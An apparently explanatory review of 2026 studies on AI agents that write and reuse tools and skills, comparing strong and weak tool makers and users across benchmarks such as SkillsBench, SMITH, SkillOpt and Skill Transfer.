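Recent agents readily make tools but often use them only once. In *CUAWright* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 776 program files while working through a varied set of desktop tasks, and ran 192 of them (24.7%) more than once. This share is close to the two in ten in the cost example. It includes files that were rerun within the same task.

More reuse does not always mean better results. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 made 21 tools during a series of simulated office tasks and used 12 of them in later tasks. With these tools, it showed no detectable gain in score over an agent with only a command line. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) recommends counting reuse separately for tasks that pass and tasks that fail, because a high total can mean that an agent keeps relying on a broken tool.

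The size of a tool also affects how often it is used. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) compares ways of making tools for science questions. Methods that wrote one long script per question produced tools that were mostly used once or twice. A method that made tools for basic operations, such as standard formulas and unit conversions, produced many that were used 10 to 50 times or more. But a unit conversion tool saves little work each time, so it must be used more often than a tool that does a whole job before it saves more work than it took to make.

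Tool reuse is most promising in jobs that repeatedly apply the same substantial procedure to new data, such as reading one supplier's invoices or diagnosing common faults in a network like the one Malik described at Microsoft. A one-off report on five items also repeats the same steps for each item, but a throwaway script is enough for that. Competition problems offer little to reuse beyond what standard software packages provide.

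## How capable must the tool maker be?

Most of the systems described so far used the strongest available model to make tools. This makes financial sense because the tool maker's price barely affects the total cost of a tool that is used often. But the strongest model does not always write the most useful tools. Some models cannot write working tools. Among those that can, experiments from 2026 suggest that having information about the tool user's errors often matters more than general ability.

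### Evidence for a stronger maker

In the LATM trials, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed in all 15 attempts to write tools for the three harder tasks, while GPT-4 succeeded in 10. The maker's size also mattered when Tam and colleagues gave tools to LFM2.5-350M, a very small model with 350 million weights. On ten kinds of puzzle, that model got 11.6% of the questions right without tools, 23.4% with tools written by Qwen3-4B (about 4 billion weights), and 41.5% with tools written by the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

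*SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared strong and weak makers of written skills under otherwise identical conditions. In the SkillOpt method, the tool user attempts a batch of tasks with the current skill. The tool maker, a second model called the optimiser, reads the records of those attempts and proposes a few additions, deletions or replacements. The system keeps the edited skill only if the user then scores higher on a separate set of tasks.

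Yang and colleagues ran this procedure once with GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, as the optimiser, and once with the tool user as its own optimiser.

| Points gained over no skill | GPT-5.5 as optimiser | User as its own optimiser | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.4 | 7.1 | 62% |
| Spreadsheets, GPT-5.4-nano | 19.0 | 11.9 | 63% |
| Question answering, GPT-5.4-mini | 4.3 | 2.4 | 56% |
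| Question answering, GPT-5.4-nano | 19.0 | 14.1 | 74% |

The stronger optimiser did better all four times. But even GPT-5.4-nano, a very small model, kept well over half of the gain when it edited its own skill.

### Five skill writers and six users

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of five models that wrote skills with six that used them. The tasks covered household chores in a text simulation, spreadsheets, software bugs, web research and multi-step tool calling.

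In each pairing, the user first attempted half of the tasks without a skill. The writer read the records of those attempts, noted up to three lessons from each, merged the lessons and wrote one skill of at most 3,000 characters. The user then attempted the other half of the tasks with the skill in its prompt. The skill's value is the user's score with it minus the score without it, averaged over three runs.

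Skills raised the score in 75% of the 150 combinations of writer, user and area, and lowered it in the other 25%, which is called negative transfer. Negative transfer was most common in household chores, where it occurred in 14 of the 30 pairings of writer and user. It was least common in spreadsheets and software, where it occurred in 4 of the 30 pairings in each area.

Huang and colleagues summarise the results with two averages. A writer's extraction efficacy is the mean gain its skills give the six users. A user's target evolvability is the mean gain it gets from the five writers' skills. On spreadsheets, for example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's skills raised the six users' scores by 14.7, 4.5, 5.3, 6.2, 3.3 and 1.2 points, so its extraction efficacy was 5.9. As a user, GPT-5.4 gained 4.3, 9.0, 14.0, 14.7 and 6.3 points from the five writers' skills, so its target evolvability was 9.7.

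| Extraction efficacy, in points | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | −0.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Spreadsheets | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Software bugs | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Web research | 3.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Tool calling | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

GPT-5.4-mini's skills helped more than those of the larger GPT-5.4 in all five areas, though the two were nearly equal on software bugs. Skills from Flash-Lite, the lighter Gemini model, helped more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in four areas. On web research, Flash-Lite answered only 14.9% of the questions correctly by itself, yet its skills raised the users' scores by 2.9 points on average. Pro answered 56.0% correctly, but its skills left the users' average score unchanged.

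Small size alone does not make a model a better skill writer. The smallest of the six models, Qwen3.5-9B, could not reliably follow the procedure for writing a skill, so Huang and colleagues tested it only as a user. Many of the gaps in the table are only a point or two, too small to support a firm ranking. In a separate test on spreadsheets, however, changing which model wrote the skill had a statistically significant effect on five of six users. Rewriting the same skill as a numbered list, bullet points, a checklist or ordinary paragraphs had no detectable effect on any of them.

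Two of the spreadsheet skills suggest why GPT-5.4 did badly as a writer. As a user, it gained 14.7 points from Flash-Lite's skill and only 4.3 from its own, although both skills were based on records of the same attempts. Flash-Lite's skill has instructions for avoiding two specific mistakes. The agent should calculate values in Python and write the results into cells, because a formula produces no value unless a spreadsheet application is running to calculate it. It should also delete rows from the bottom up, because deleting a row shifts every row below it. GPT-5.4's skill has advice such as "Resolve the contract before coding" and "Edit minimally and safely", which is sensible but would not prevent either mistake.

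Huang and colleagues also tested the idea beyond that pair. They told the writer to explain why failures happen, give specific steps and list actions to avoid. This improved the skills in all nine combinations of user and area tested, by 1.55 points on average. When they asked instead for general qualities such as clarity, completeness and good structure, the skills got worse by 0.59 points. Some of a writer's results therefore depend on its habits, which a better prompt can change.

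The ranking of writers also depended on the software the users worked in. Huang and colleagues repeated part of the spreadsheet test in Codex and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three of the five writers. This time GPT-5.4's skills helped most, raising scores by an average of 2.0 points. Qwen3.5-35B's made no difference on average, and GPT-5.4-mini's lowered scores by 0.9. The full results are good evidence that the strongest model is not always the best writer, but they don't show that lighter models are better in general.

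### Can a small model write skills for a larger one?

*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) had models develop skills from their own work and then gave those skills to other models. After each round of practice tasks, the system adds recurring mistakes and successful strategies to a set of notes called the wiki. It then proposes one change to the skills and keeps the change only if it improves the score on a separate set of tasks. The notes remain even when the system rejects a change, so later proposals can avoid the same failure.

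The table compares skills from Qwen-3.5-4B with skills from the much larger Qwen-3.6-27B, on maths questions and on spreadsheets.

| Percent correct | Maths, no skill | Maths, 4B's skills | Maths, 27B's skills | Spreadsheets, no skill | Spreadsheets, 4B's skills | Spreadsheets, 27B's skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 29.1 | 49.7 | 59.7 | 14.6 | 21.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 28.2 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 50.5 |
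| Qwen-3.6-27B | 33.9 | 62.6 | 61.9 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33.9 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 48.3 | 37.1 | 72.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 33.0 | 67.5 | 73.9 | 50.5 | 18.1 | 63.4 |
| Average | 31.6 | 62.8 | 65.7 | 35.7 | 28.4 | 60.1 |

On maths, the small model's skills were almost as useful as the large model's. Gemma-4-31B scored 73.1% with the small model's skills and 56.7% with skills it had developed itself. On spreadsheets, the small model's skills lowered the average score, while the large model's raised it by more than 24 points.

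Tang and colleagues examined why Gemini-3.5-Flash's spreadsheet score fell from 50.5% to 18.1% when it used skills written by Qwen-3.5-4B. The skills were full of workarounds for Qwen's own weaknesses, such as writing Python commands on a single line. Keeping to single lines prevented errors by Qwen but stopped Gemini from writing one script for the whole job. The skills also split spreadsheet checks into many small steps, and Gemini sometimes reached its action limit before it finished.

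The maths result may partly reflect the test's multiple-choice format. Yang and colleagues used the same benchmark, and one rule their optimiser wrote was that when several answers are true, the model should prefer the strongest one that can be justified. A small model could discover and write down a rule like that without being good at mathematics. If the WikiSkill rules were similar, they would be easy to pass on to any model.

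A model can also write a skill that it cannot follow itself. On questions about long documents, skills written by Qwen-3.5-4B lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised Qwen-3.6-27B's from 42.1% to 52.9%. The small model tended to lose track of the search steps and go back to its usual way of reading, while the larger model followed them. Similarly, in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo could write a working bracket function but solved few bracket questions by itself.

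### Whose mistakes should a skill be based on?

A skill's quality depends on both its writer and the attempts the writer reads about. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, varied whose attempts were used in a study of workplace tasks. Skills based on a single model's attempts led to test scores between 36.0% and 59.4% when other models used them, while skills based on several models' attempts led to 73.1%. Among the single models, the weaker ones provided more useful records, which Belikova and colleagues attribute to the value of seeing imperfect attempts.

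Huang and colleagues found the opposite on spreadsheets. They had GPT-5.4-mini write one skill from GPT-5.4's attempts and another from those of Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the six models that used the skills. The skill based on GPT-5.4's attempts raised all six models' scores, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. The skill based on Qwen3.5-9B's attempts helped some models a little and lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points.

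The mix of successes and failures in the records may explain part of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues varied this mix in a further experiment and found that records containing only failures produced the worst skills. Otherwise, the best mix depended on the task. Spreadsheet skills were better when most attempts had succeeded, while skills for household chores were better when most had failed, because the failures revealed actions that the simulation does not allow. A weak model's records can therefore be useful if it sometimes succeeds, but a model that always fails gives the skill writer little to recommend.

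### Training a small model to make tools

Tam and colleagues instead trained a small model to make and use tools. Their method, SMITH (Schema-grounded Multi-task Iterative Tool Honing), applies reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B. The model attempts each task many times, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Half the tasks involve making a tool, and the other half involve using one.

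To make a tool, the model reads four solved questions and writes a Python function and a schema. Three rewards cover different ways in which a tool can fail:

- The model earns 0.5 if the function and the schema agree on the tool's name and inputs.
- It earns up to 1 for the share of 16 new questions that a copy of the model answers correctly with the tool. The copy sees the schema but not the code, and an answer counts only if it comes from a successful call.
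- A judge, also a language model, awards up to 1 for the quality of the code and schema, or −0.5 if the code contains a syntax error.

When using tools, the model receives a question and the schemas of one suitable tool and two unrelated ones. A correct answer scores up to 2, falling to 0.6 if the model uses all five allowed turns.

The four solved questions are easy, and the 16 test questions come from the hardest level. A function that solves only quadratic equations might work on easy examples but would fail on an equation with a fifth power. The model therefore earns a high reward only for tools that implement the general method. LATM, by contrast, tested its tools on questions as hard as the examples.

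Training covered 13 kinds of puzzle. Tam and colleagues then tested the model on 10 other kinds and compared it with several alternatives. In each case, the model used its own tools.

| Model and method | Percent correct on unseen kinds of puzzle |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, LATM | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, LATM, after training on GPT-4.1's tools | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, LATM | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, CRAFT | 76.5 |
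| Qwen3-4B, SMITH | 79.9 |

SMITH raised the small model from well below the larger one to almost 6 points above it. The small model also did better by learning from the results of its own tools than by imitating tools written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. But with CRAFT's retrieved functions, the same small model scored 76.5% without any training. A better procedure can make up for a large difference in size, although the size difference here is smaller than the model names suggest, because Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token.

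The trained model's tools were also useful to other models. LFM2.5-350M answered 42.9% of the questions correctly with them, compared with 41.5% with the 30B model's tools. This 1.4-point gap is too small to show that either set was better. The effect of training is much clearer, since LFM2.5-350M scored only 23.4% with the untrained 4B model's tools.

The small maker's tools also worked for a larger user model. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 74.5% on the unseen puzzles with SMITH's tools and 71.9% with its own. On questions about large tables, it scored 38.8% with SMITH's tools and 0.7% with its own. The table result is weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests, because each model had only one chance to write a tool for the whole test and a single bad function could ruin the score.

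An earlier version of the training went wrong because of a flaw in its rewards. Between the fifth and seventh training steps, the share of tools that failed the basic format check rose from 2.6% to 28.6%. The model had begun to split its code into several functions, and the name in the schema often matched none of them. Such tools earned no reward from the format check, but the judge gave higher scores to code in this style and only halved them when the name didn't match. Tam and colleagues fixed this by setting the judge's score to zero in these cases too.

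Training also did not make up for a weak starting point. SMITH raised the score of IBM's Granite-3.3-8B on the unseen puzzles from 22.0% to 28.5%, while Qwen3-4B, with half as many weights, scored 58.3% without this training.

### Does one model need to do both jobs?

Tam and colleagues present SMITH as an argument against separating the tool maker from the tool user. A strong model that writes tools but never calls them isn't rewarded in training for making schemas easy to use, whereas a model that calls its own tools gets a lower reward whenever a schema is unclear.

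They tested this with one separated pair, a model trained to make tools and another 4B model trained to use them. The pair scored 58.9% on the unseen puzzles, while the full version of SMITH scored 78.3% on the same tests. This large gap doesn't isolate the effect of separation, because the pair's tool maker was already weak, scoring 59.4% without the specially trained user. Tam and colleagues compare the pair with a score of 68.8%, but that score belongs to a different tool maker. A fair test would need a separated pair with an equally good maker, and preferably several such pairs.

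SMITH's other results also weaken the case for using one model in both roles. Its tools helped two models that had taken no part in the training, one less than a tenth of its size and another with several times as many weights. The experiments support letting a maker learn from how a model uses its tools, but they do not show that the same model must go on to use them. Tam and colleagues trained no model larger than 8 billion weights, so it is unknown whether the same training would help a frontier model.

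### Why do the findings differ?

What the maker knew when it wrote the tool explains much of the disagreement between experiments. A strong model that has never seen the user at work can write a tool that makes the user perform worse. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to write skills from a short description of each task, its skill for questions about office documents cut GPT-5.4's score from 50.0% to 20.4%. GPT-5.4 reached 62.8% with SkillOpt, which edits a skill in response to the user's attempts.

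*Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for three models working on spreadsheets and tables. Its method, PASE, revises skills using records of attempts and keeps only revisions that improve a test score.

| Average percent correct | No skill | Skill from a task description | Skill revised with PASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0 | 46.2 | 62.8 |
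| Qwen3.7-Plus | 45.2 | 52.3 | 66.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.9 | 45.2 | 59.1 |

The same model wrote and used the skills in each row, so its general ability stayed the same. Revising the skill raised scores by about 14 to 17 points more than writing it from a description did. That difference is much larger than the gaps between writers in Huang and colleagues' study, where every writer had already read about the user's attempts. That shared information probably explains why GPT-5.4's greater ability made so little difference there.

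A tool also has to suit its user. Yang and colleagues tuned a spreadsheet skill for GPT-5.4, and it improved GPT-5.4-nano's score by 3.0 points. A skill tuned for nano improved its score by 19.0 points when GPT-5.5 was the optimiser and by 11.9 when nano did the editing. On this task, nano working from its own mistakes made a better skill for itself than a process aimed at a stronger model did. On maths, however, nano gained slightly more from the skill tuned for GPT-5.4 (5.6 points) than from the one tuned for nano (4.0).

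The same applies to the user's job. Belikova and colleagues developed PDF-handling skills for two professions. The project managers' version raised scores on project managers' tasks by 11.7 points, and the data scientists' version raised scores on theirs by 6.2. Swapping the two versions lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

A tool maker can also fit its tools too closely to one user. Tam and colleagues tried a version of SMITH in which LFM2.5-350M tested the tools during training. This version did best on the kinds of puzzle used in training, but on new kinds LFM2.5-350M scored 30.2% with its tools, compared with 42.9% with tools from the standard version. Qwen-3.5-4B's one-line Python commands caused a similar problem, because they suited the model that needed them but hindered others.

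The demands on the maker depend partly on the tool's form. When writing a function, the maker mainly has to get the code right, which GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to do in 2023. Written advice has to address the mistakes of the model that reads it. PASE combines the two by moving repeatable steps out of the written skill and into programs. Wang and colleagues had three models write skills for one another, and in all nine pairings PASE's skills beat those of Trace2Skill, a method that produces mainly written advice, by at least 3 points. The methods differ in other ways too, so form may not explain the whole gap. In a closer comparison with Qwen3.6-27B, written skills averaged 66.6%, programs 67.8% and the combination 69.3%, so form made a fairly small difference on these tasks.

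Learning from the tool user's attempts is much more expensive than writing a tool once. SkillOpt used 21.4 million tokens to develop its spreadsheet skill for GPT-5.5. At late-2026 input prices, those tokens would cost about $2 on Claude Haiku 5.5 and $171 on Claude Fable 5.2, before any extra charge for output. If each use saves 1.6 cents, recovering the $171 takes about 11,000 uses. The cost is lower when the tool user is a cheap model, because it makes the repeated attempts and the expensive model only reads the records and proposes edits. The method also needs tasks that a program can score. Microsoft's *SkillOpt*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, recommends it only where automatic evaluation or a reliable verifier exists.

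A developer who has such tasks can let several models write a tool, test each version with the intended user, and keep the one that works best. Reading the tools is a poor substitute for testing them, since GPT-5.4 did no better than chance when Huang and colleagues asked it to pick the more useful of two skills. But the test needs a fair number of tasks. If a model would average about 50% with either of two skills, its scores on separate sets of 200 tasks can still differ by nearly 10 points by chance.

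## How weak can the tool user be?

A very weak model can use a tool that leaves it little to do. In the LATM experiments, even ada, the weakest model, could usually call the remainder function. In the SMITH tests, functions helped a model with only 350 million weights. Written skills require more of the model, and some weak models do worse with a good skill than with none.

### What using a tool requires

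*SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi et al., 2026) compares two successful runs in a text simulation of a house. In one, the agent opens two drawers, goes to a desk and a bed, and takes a book. In the other, it goes to two shelves, opens two drawers and takes a mug. Both runs follow the same procedure, in which the agent goes to the next place, opens it if it is closed, and looks for the object, repeating these steps until it finds it.

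A model reusing this procedure must recognise that the request is a search, turn the request into an input (the mug), carry out the steps, and read the result, which may be that the mug is not in the house. With a written skill, the model does all of this itself, including keeping track of where it has already looked. SKILL-DISCO turns the procedure into a Python function with a loop, so the model only has to choose the function, pass it the word "mug" and read the result.

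A rough calculation shows why moving steps into a function helps a weak model more than a strong one. Suppose the strong model gets each step of a procedure right 99% of the time and the weak model 95%. Over ten steps, the strong model succeeds about 90% of the time and the weak one about 60%. If a function handles eight of those steps, the success rates rise to about 98% and 90%. This assumes that errors are independent and that neither model recovers from one.

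Guo and colleagues found that their functions raised success rates and reduced the number of turns for models of several sizes, including small models using functions distilled from a stronger model's runs. Their method tests each function on separate tasks and discards those that keep failing. They designed it for settings with a limited number of states, where each action has a predictable result, so it suits tasks in a simulated house or on a web form better than reviewing a colleague's work.

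Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, reached a different conclusion about code. They had 11 models write skills from their own earlier tasks, as text or Python functions, and use them on later tasks.

| Average change in success, in points | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| One skill for each whole task | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| One skill for each subtask | +1.9 | +0.5 |

Text did better than code in both rows. But Feng and colleagues kept any function that loaded without an error, while SKILL-DISCO kept only those that worked on new tasks. A model can ignore a bad line of advice more easily than it can repair a bad function partway through a task. With whole-task functions, GPT-OSS-120B's score on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, fell from 27.3% to 1.0%.

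The scope of a skill mattered at least as much as its format. Skills for a single subtask helped on average, while skills for a whole task hurt. So a narrow function is easy to use partly because it is narrow. The advantage of code also depends on someone having tested it.

### Human-written skills in SkillsBench

The broadest evidence on written skills comes from *SkillsBench*, a benchmark that Li, Chen and colleagues released in February 2026. Its 84 tasks span 11 fields and include analysing hedge funds' regulatory filings and building pivot tables in Excel. Most would take a human specialist more than an hour. Contributors from universities and companies supplied the tasks, along with skills that people had written or selected for each.

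Skills had to cover a class of problems, and both software and reviewers checked them for leaked solutions, because a skill that contained the answer would ruin the experiment. The task instructions did not specify which skill to use. Li and colleagues ran seven combinations of a model and a harness (the program that runs the model as an agent) on each task, with and without the skills, and used a fixed set of tests to determine whether each attempt passed.

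The skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 points, from about 24% to 41%. All seven combinations improved, by 13.6 to 23.3 points. The differences between fields were much larger.

| Percent passed | No skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 34.2 | 86.1 |
| Manufacturing | 1.0 | 42.9 |
| Finance | 12.5 | 27.6 |
| Mathematics | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| Software engineering | 34.4 | 38.9 |

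Li and colleagues suggest that models learn a lot about programming and mathematics in training, but little about specialised procedures such as combining clinical data from different sources. Skills lowered the score on 16 of the 84 tasks, in one case by 39.3 points.

Skills that the models wrote for themselves gave no benefit on average. Scores fell by 1.3 points across the five of seven combinations tested this way. Some skills were too vague to help, such as advice to use the pandas library for data processing with no details of how. In other cases the model failed to identify that the task needed special knowledge.

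The result was worse in a later version of the paper by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), where one session wrote the skill and a fresh session had to use it. Three strong models scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skill. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the second session never opened or mentioned the skill. The models also wrote their skills before attempting the task, whereas the methods in the previous section that worked well gave the writer records of real attempts. SkillsBench is therefore evidence against writing a skill from a task description, and weaker evidence against model-written skills in general.

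### Can a small model with skills replace a large one?

In the February results, Claude Haiku 4.5 with skills passed 27.7% of the tasks, more than the 22.0% that the larger Claude Opus 4.5 passed without them. But Opus with skills passed 45.3%, so skills widened its lead over Haiku from 11.0 points to 17.6. Copying a skill to the larger model costs almost nothing, so a buyer should usually compare the two models with the same skill. The smaller model can still be the better purchase if it succeeds often enough for the job.

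The later version covers 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. The average gain was almost the same, at 16.6 points, but individual gains ranged from 4.1 to 25.7. All the models below ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

| Model | No skills (%) | With skills (%) | Gain (points) | Runs in which it used a task's skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 | 92.0 |
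| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7 | 54.1 | 8.4 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 52.8 | 19.0 | 54.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9 | 41.4 | 11.5 | 62.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 16.8 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 46.4 |

A low score without skills did not mean a small gain from using them. MiniMax M2.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite started two points apart, but MiniMax gained four times as much.

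Flash Lite often failed at the first of the four jobs, using a task's skill in fewer than half of its runs. But that explains only part of its shortfall. It passed 29.8% of the runs in which it did use a skill, and the same pass rate on every task would still have left it behind all the other models.

The harness also affects whether a model uses its skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro used them in 54.0% of runs in OpenHands and 90.4% in Google's Gemini CLI. Its gain was 19.0 points in OpenHands and 24.8 in Gemini CLI. If a weak model doesn't use its skills, a developer could try it in another harness before replacing it.

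Skills sometimes let a much cheaper model replace an expensive one. GPT-5.4 Mini with skills passed 41.4% of tasks at $0.30 per attempt, while Claude Opus 4.7 without skills passed 42.1% in the same harness at $10.99. The saving is smaller against GPT-5.5, which passed 51.5% without skills at $1.73.

Skills lowered scores on 13 of the 87 tasks, though by no more than 7.4 points on average over all the models. Li and colleagues found three recurring problems in runs from these tasks. Some skills recommended a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked, some displaced a better approach that the model would have taken by itself, and some led the model to use specialised software that it could not debug. Long skills were also less useful. The tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for those with the shortest, although the longest group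 had only five tasks.

More recent models have made price an even worse guide to which models can use a skill. Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), a set of test runs last updated on 19 November, ranks DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first, at 69.8% with skills and $0.09 per test. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6% at $4.52, fifty times the cost. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 60.5% at $0.21, ahead of the much more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol at 54.1%. A high score doesn't show how much the skills helped, since a model may do well without them. But for ten models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and the small Qwen 3.8 27B, Vals AI also reports the gain from skills, which ranged from 17.6 to 25.4 points. Mercury 2.5, ranked last, passed only 18.1% with skills.

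These are favourable conditions. Reviewers gave the benchmark's skills an average of 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which describes the design of a new benchmark, points out that nearly all the evidence on skills comes from tests where someone picked the right skill for the task. The new benchmark will also test agents that must choose from an installed library.

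### When a skill that helps a strong model hurts a weak one

*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found many cases where weak models could not use a good skill, although the average gains in SkillsBench suggest that most models can. It took public skills that improved a strong model's results and gave them to weaker models from the same family. The skills covered spreadsheets, questions about old US Treasury bulletins, and data analysis, and included Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill.

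| Percent passed | Weak user, no skill | Weak user, original skill | Weak user, adapted skill | Strong model, no skill → original skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 | 59.0 → 67.5 |
| Spreadsheets, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 | 59.0 → 67.5 |
| Spreadsheets, Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 | 55.0 → 59.5 |
| Treasury bulletins, GPT-4.1-mini | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 | 52.9 → 57.1 |
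| Treasury bulletins, GPT-5.4-mini | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 | 52.9 → 57.1 |
| Data analysis, GPT-4.1-mini | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 | 82.0 → 86.0 |
| Data analysis, GPT-5.4-mini | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 82.0 → 86.0 |
| Data analysis, Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 72.7 → 74.0 |

The strong model was GPT-5.4 for the GPT users and Qwen3.5-122B for the Qwen users. In six of the eight settings, the weak user did worse with the original skill than with none. Some of the differences amount to only a few answers. For example, GPT-4.1-mini's drop from 17.1% to 8.6% on the 70 Treasury bulletin questions means six correct answers instead of twelve. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance than these individual differences.

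Lan and colleagues suspected that the strong model was adding steps missing from the skill, such as inspecting a file before editing it. People who write skills with a strong model would never notice the omission. Lan and colleagues compared the two models' runs on the same task to find such steps.

The strong model first attempts a set of about 20 practice tasks with the original skill. Only the tasks it solves stay in the set, because the others provide no good run to compare with. The weak model then attempts the same tasks.

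Next, a language model reads both runs and labels every step with a general role (setup, execution, validation, recovery from an error, output or other) and a short description, such as "output workbook save". It reads the runs together so that it gives the same step the same description in both.

A program then lines up the two lists of steps at the lowest possible cost, keeping each list in order. The costs are:

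- 0 for a pair with the same role and the same description
- 0.5 for the same role but a different description
- 0.75 for a different role but the same description
- 1 for a pair that differs in both, and 1 for every step left without a partner

In the paper's worked example, each run has five steps and the lowest total penalty for aligning them is 4.0. Dividing by the total number of steps gives 4.0 / (5 + 5) = 0.40, where 0 would mean identical procedures. Lan and colleagues define the scale from 0 to 1, but two five-step runs cannot score above 0.5, because pairing their steps in order gives a penalty of at most 1 per pair, or 5 in total. A score of 0.40 therefore means that the two models worked in very different ways.

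Fixing the skill takes more information than the score provides, so another model compares the steps and looks for five kinds of difference: a missing step, a step done less thoroughly, an extra step that fails, steps in the wrong order, and a skill that the weak model should have opened but didn't. It groups differences that recur across tasks and writes a suggested change for each group. A further model edits the skill. The weak model tries the practice tasks again with the new version, and the cycle repeats up to six times. The version that does best on 30 separate tasks becomes the adapted skill.

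One repair to the spreadsheet skill shows why several rounds can be necessary. GPT-4.1-mini often saved a workbook without checking it, so the first edit pushed it to recalculate the formulas. It did, saw no errors and stopped, although the values could still be wrong or in the wrong place. On one task it checked cells D4 to G4 when the results belonged in D3 to G3. GPT-5.4 had reopened the workbook and read the cells that mattered. The next suggestion was therefore much more specific. It said GPT-4.1-mini should reopen the saved file and check the cells named in the request, several edited rows, and one row that should not have changed.

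The adapted skill for GPT-5.4-mini also replaced a rule that was too broad. Anthropic's original required the agent to always use Excel formulas instead of calculating values in Python. Under the new version, the agent should use formulas when the workbook should update later, and can use fixed values when the user requests them. A strong model might make that exception without being told.

### How much did the adapted skills help?

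On spreadsheets, GPT-4.1-mini scored 15.5% with no skill, 25.5% with the original skill and 48.5% with the adapted one. The adapted skill closed 55% of the gap to GPT-5.4 that the original had left. This was by far the best of the eight results; in the other seven settings, the adapted skills gained between 1.5 and 8.7 points over no skill. Much of the improvement over the original skills came from undoing the harm they had done.

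Comparison with the strong model improves the edits, at least for GPT-4.1-mini, the weaker GPT model. EvoSkill, an earlier method that improves a skill by studying only the weak model's failures, brought GPT-4.1-mini to 36.5% on spreadsheets, 12 points lower than the method that includes the comparison. For GPT-5.4-mini, the two methods were within three points of each other on all three sets of tasks.

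The spreadsheet skills also worked on a related task. On 250 questions about tables from Wikipedia, GPT-4.1-mini scored 69.2% with its adapted skill and 44.4% with the original. GPT-5.4-mini, which was already at 75.6%, gained two points.

GPT-5.4 benefited too, although nobody had adapted the skills for it. Its spreadsheet score rose from 67.5% with the original skill to 76.5% with the version for GPT-4.1-mini and 81.3% with the version for GPT-5.4-mini. Lan and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-5.4 often checks its work without being told, but not always, and the new skill makes the check compulsory. As a result, when both models used the same adapted skill, GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.4-mini by 30 points, about the same as its earlier lead of 28.

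One set of figures does not fit the explanation neatly. The original spreadsheet skill brought GPT-5.4-mini's procedure much closer to GPT-5.4's, cutting the average difference score from 0.227 to 0.111, but GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. The same happened on Treasury bulletins. So working more like a strong model is not enough to improve a weak model's results. A weak model may copy most of a demanding procedure but miss the one check the procedure depends on, and so fail where its own simpler method would have worked.

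Adapting a skill in this way takes about 50 tasks with known answers, repeated runs by the weak model, and a strong model to diagnose the differences. That effort may be reasonable for a skill that a company uses thousands of times. Testing the model that will use the skill on the same tasks with and without it takes less work, and would have exposed the harm in all six cases.

### The same skill on different models

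Google ran a simple version of that test on several generations of its own models. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes a skill for writing programs that call Gemini. Models are trained before the newest programming packages come out, so they tend to write code for old ones. The skill lists the current models and packages, gives short code samples and points to the documentation.

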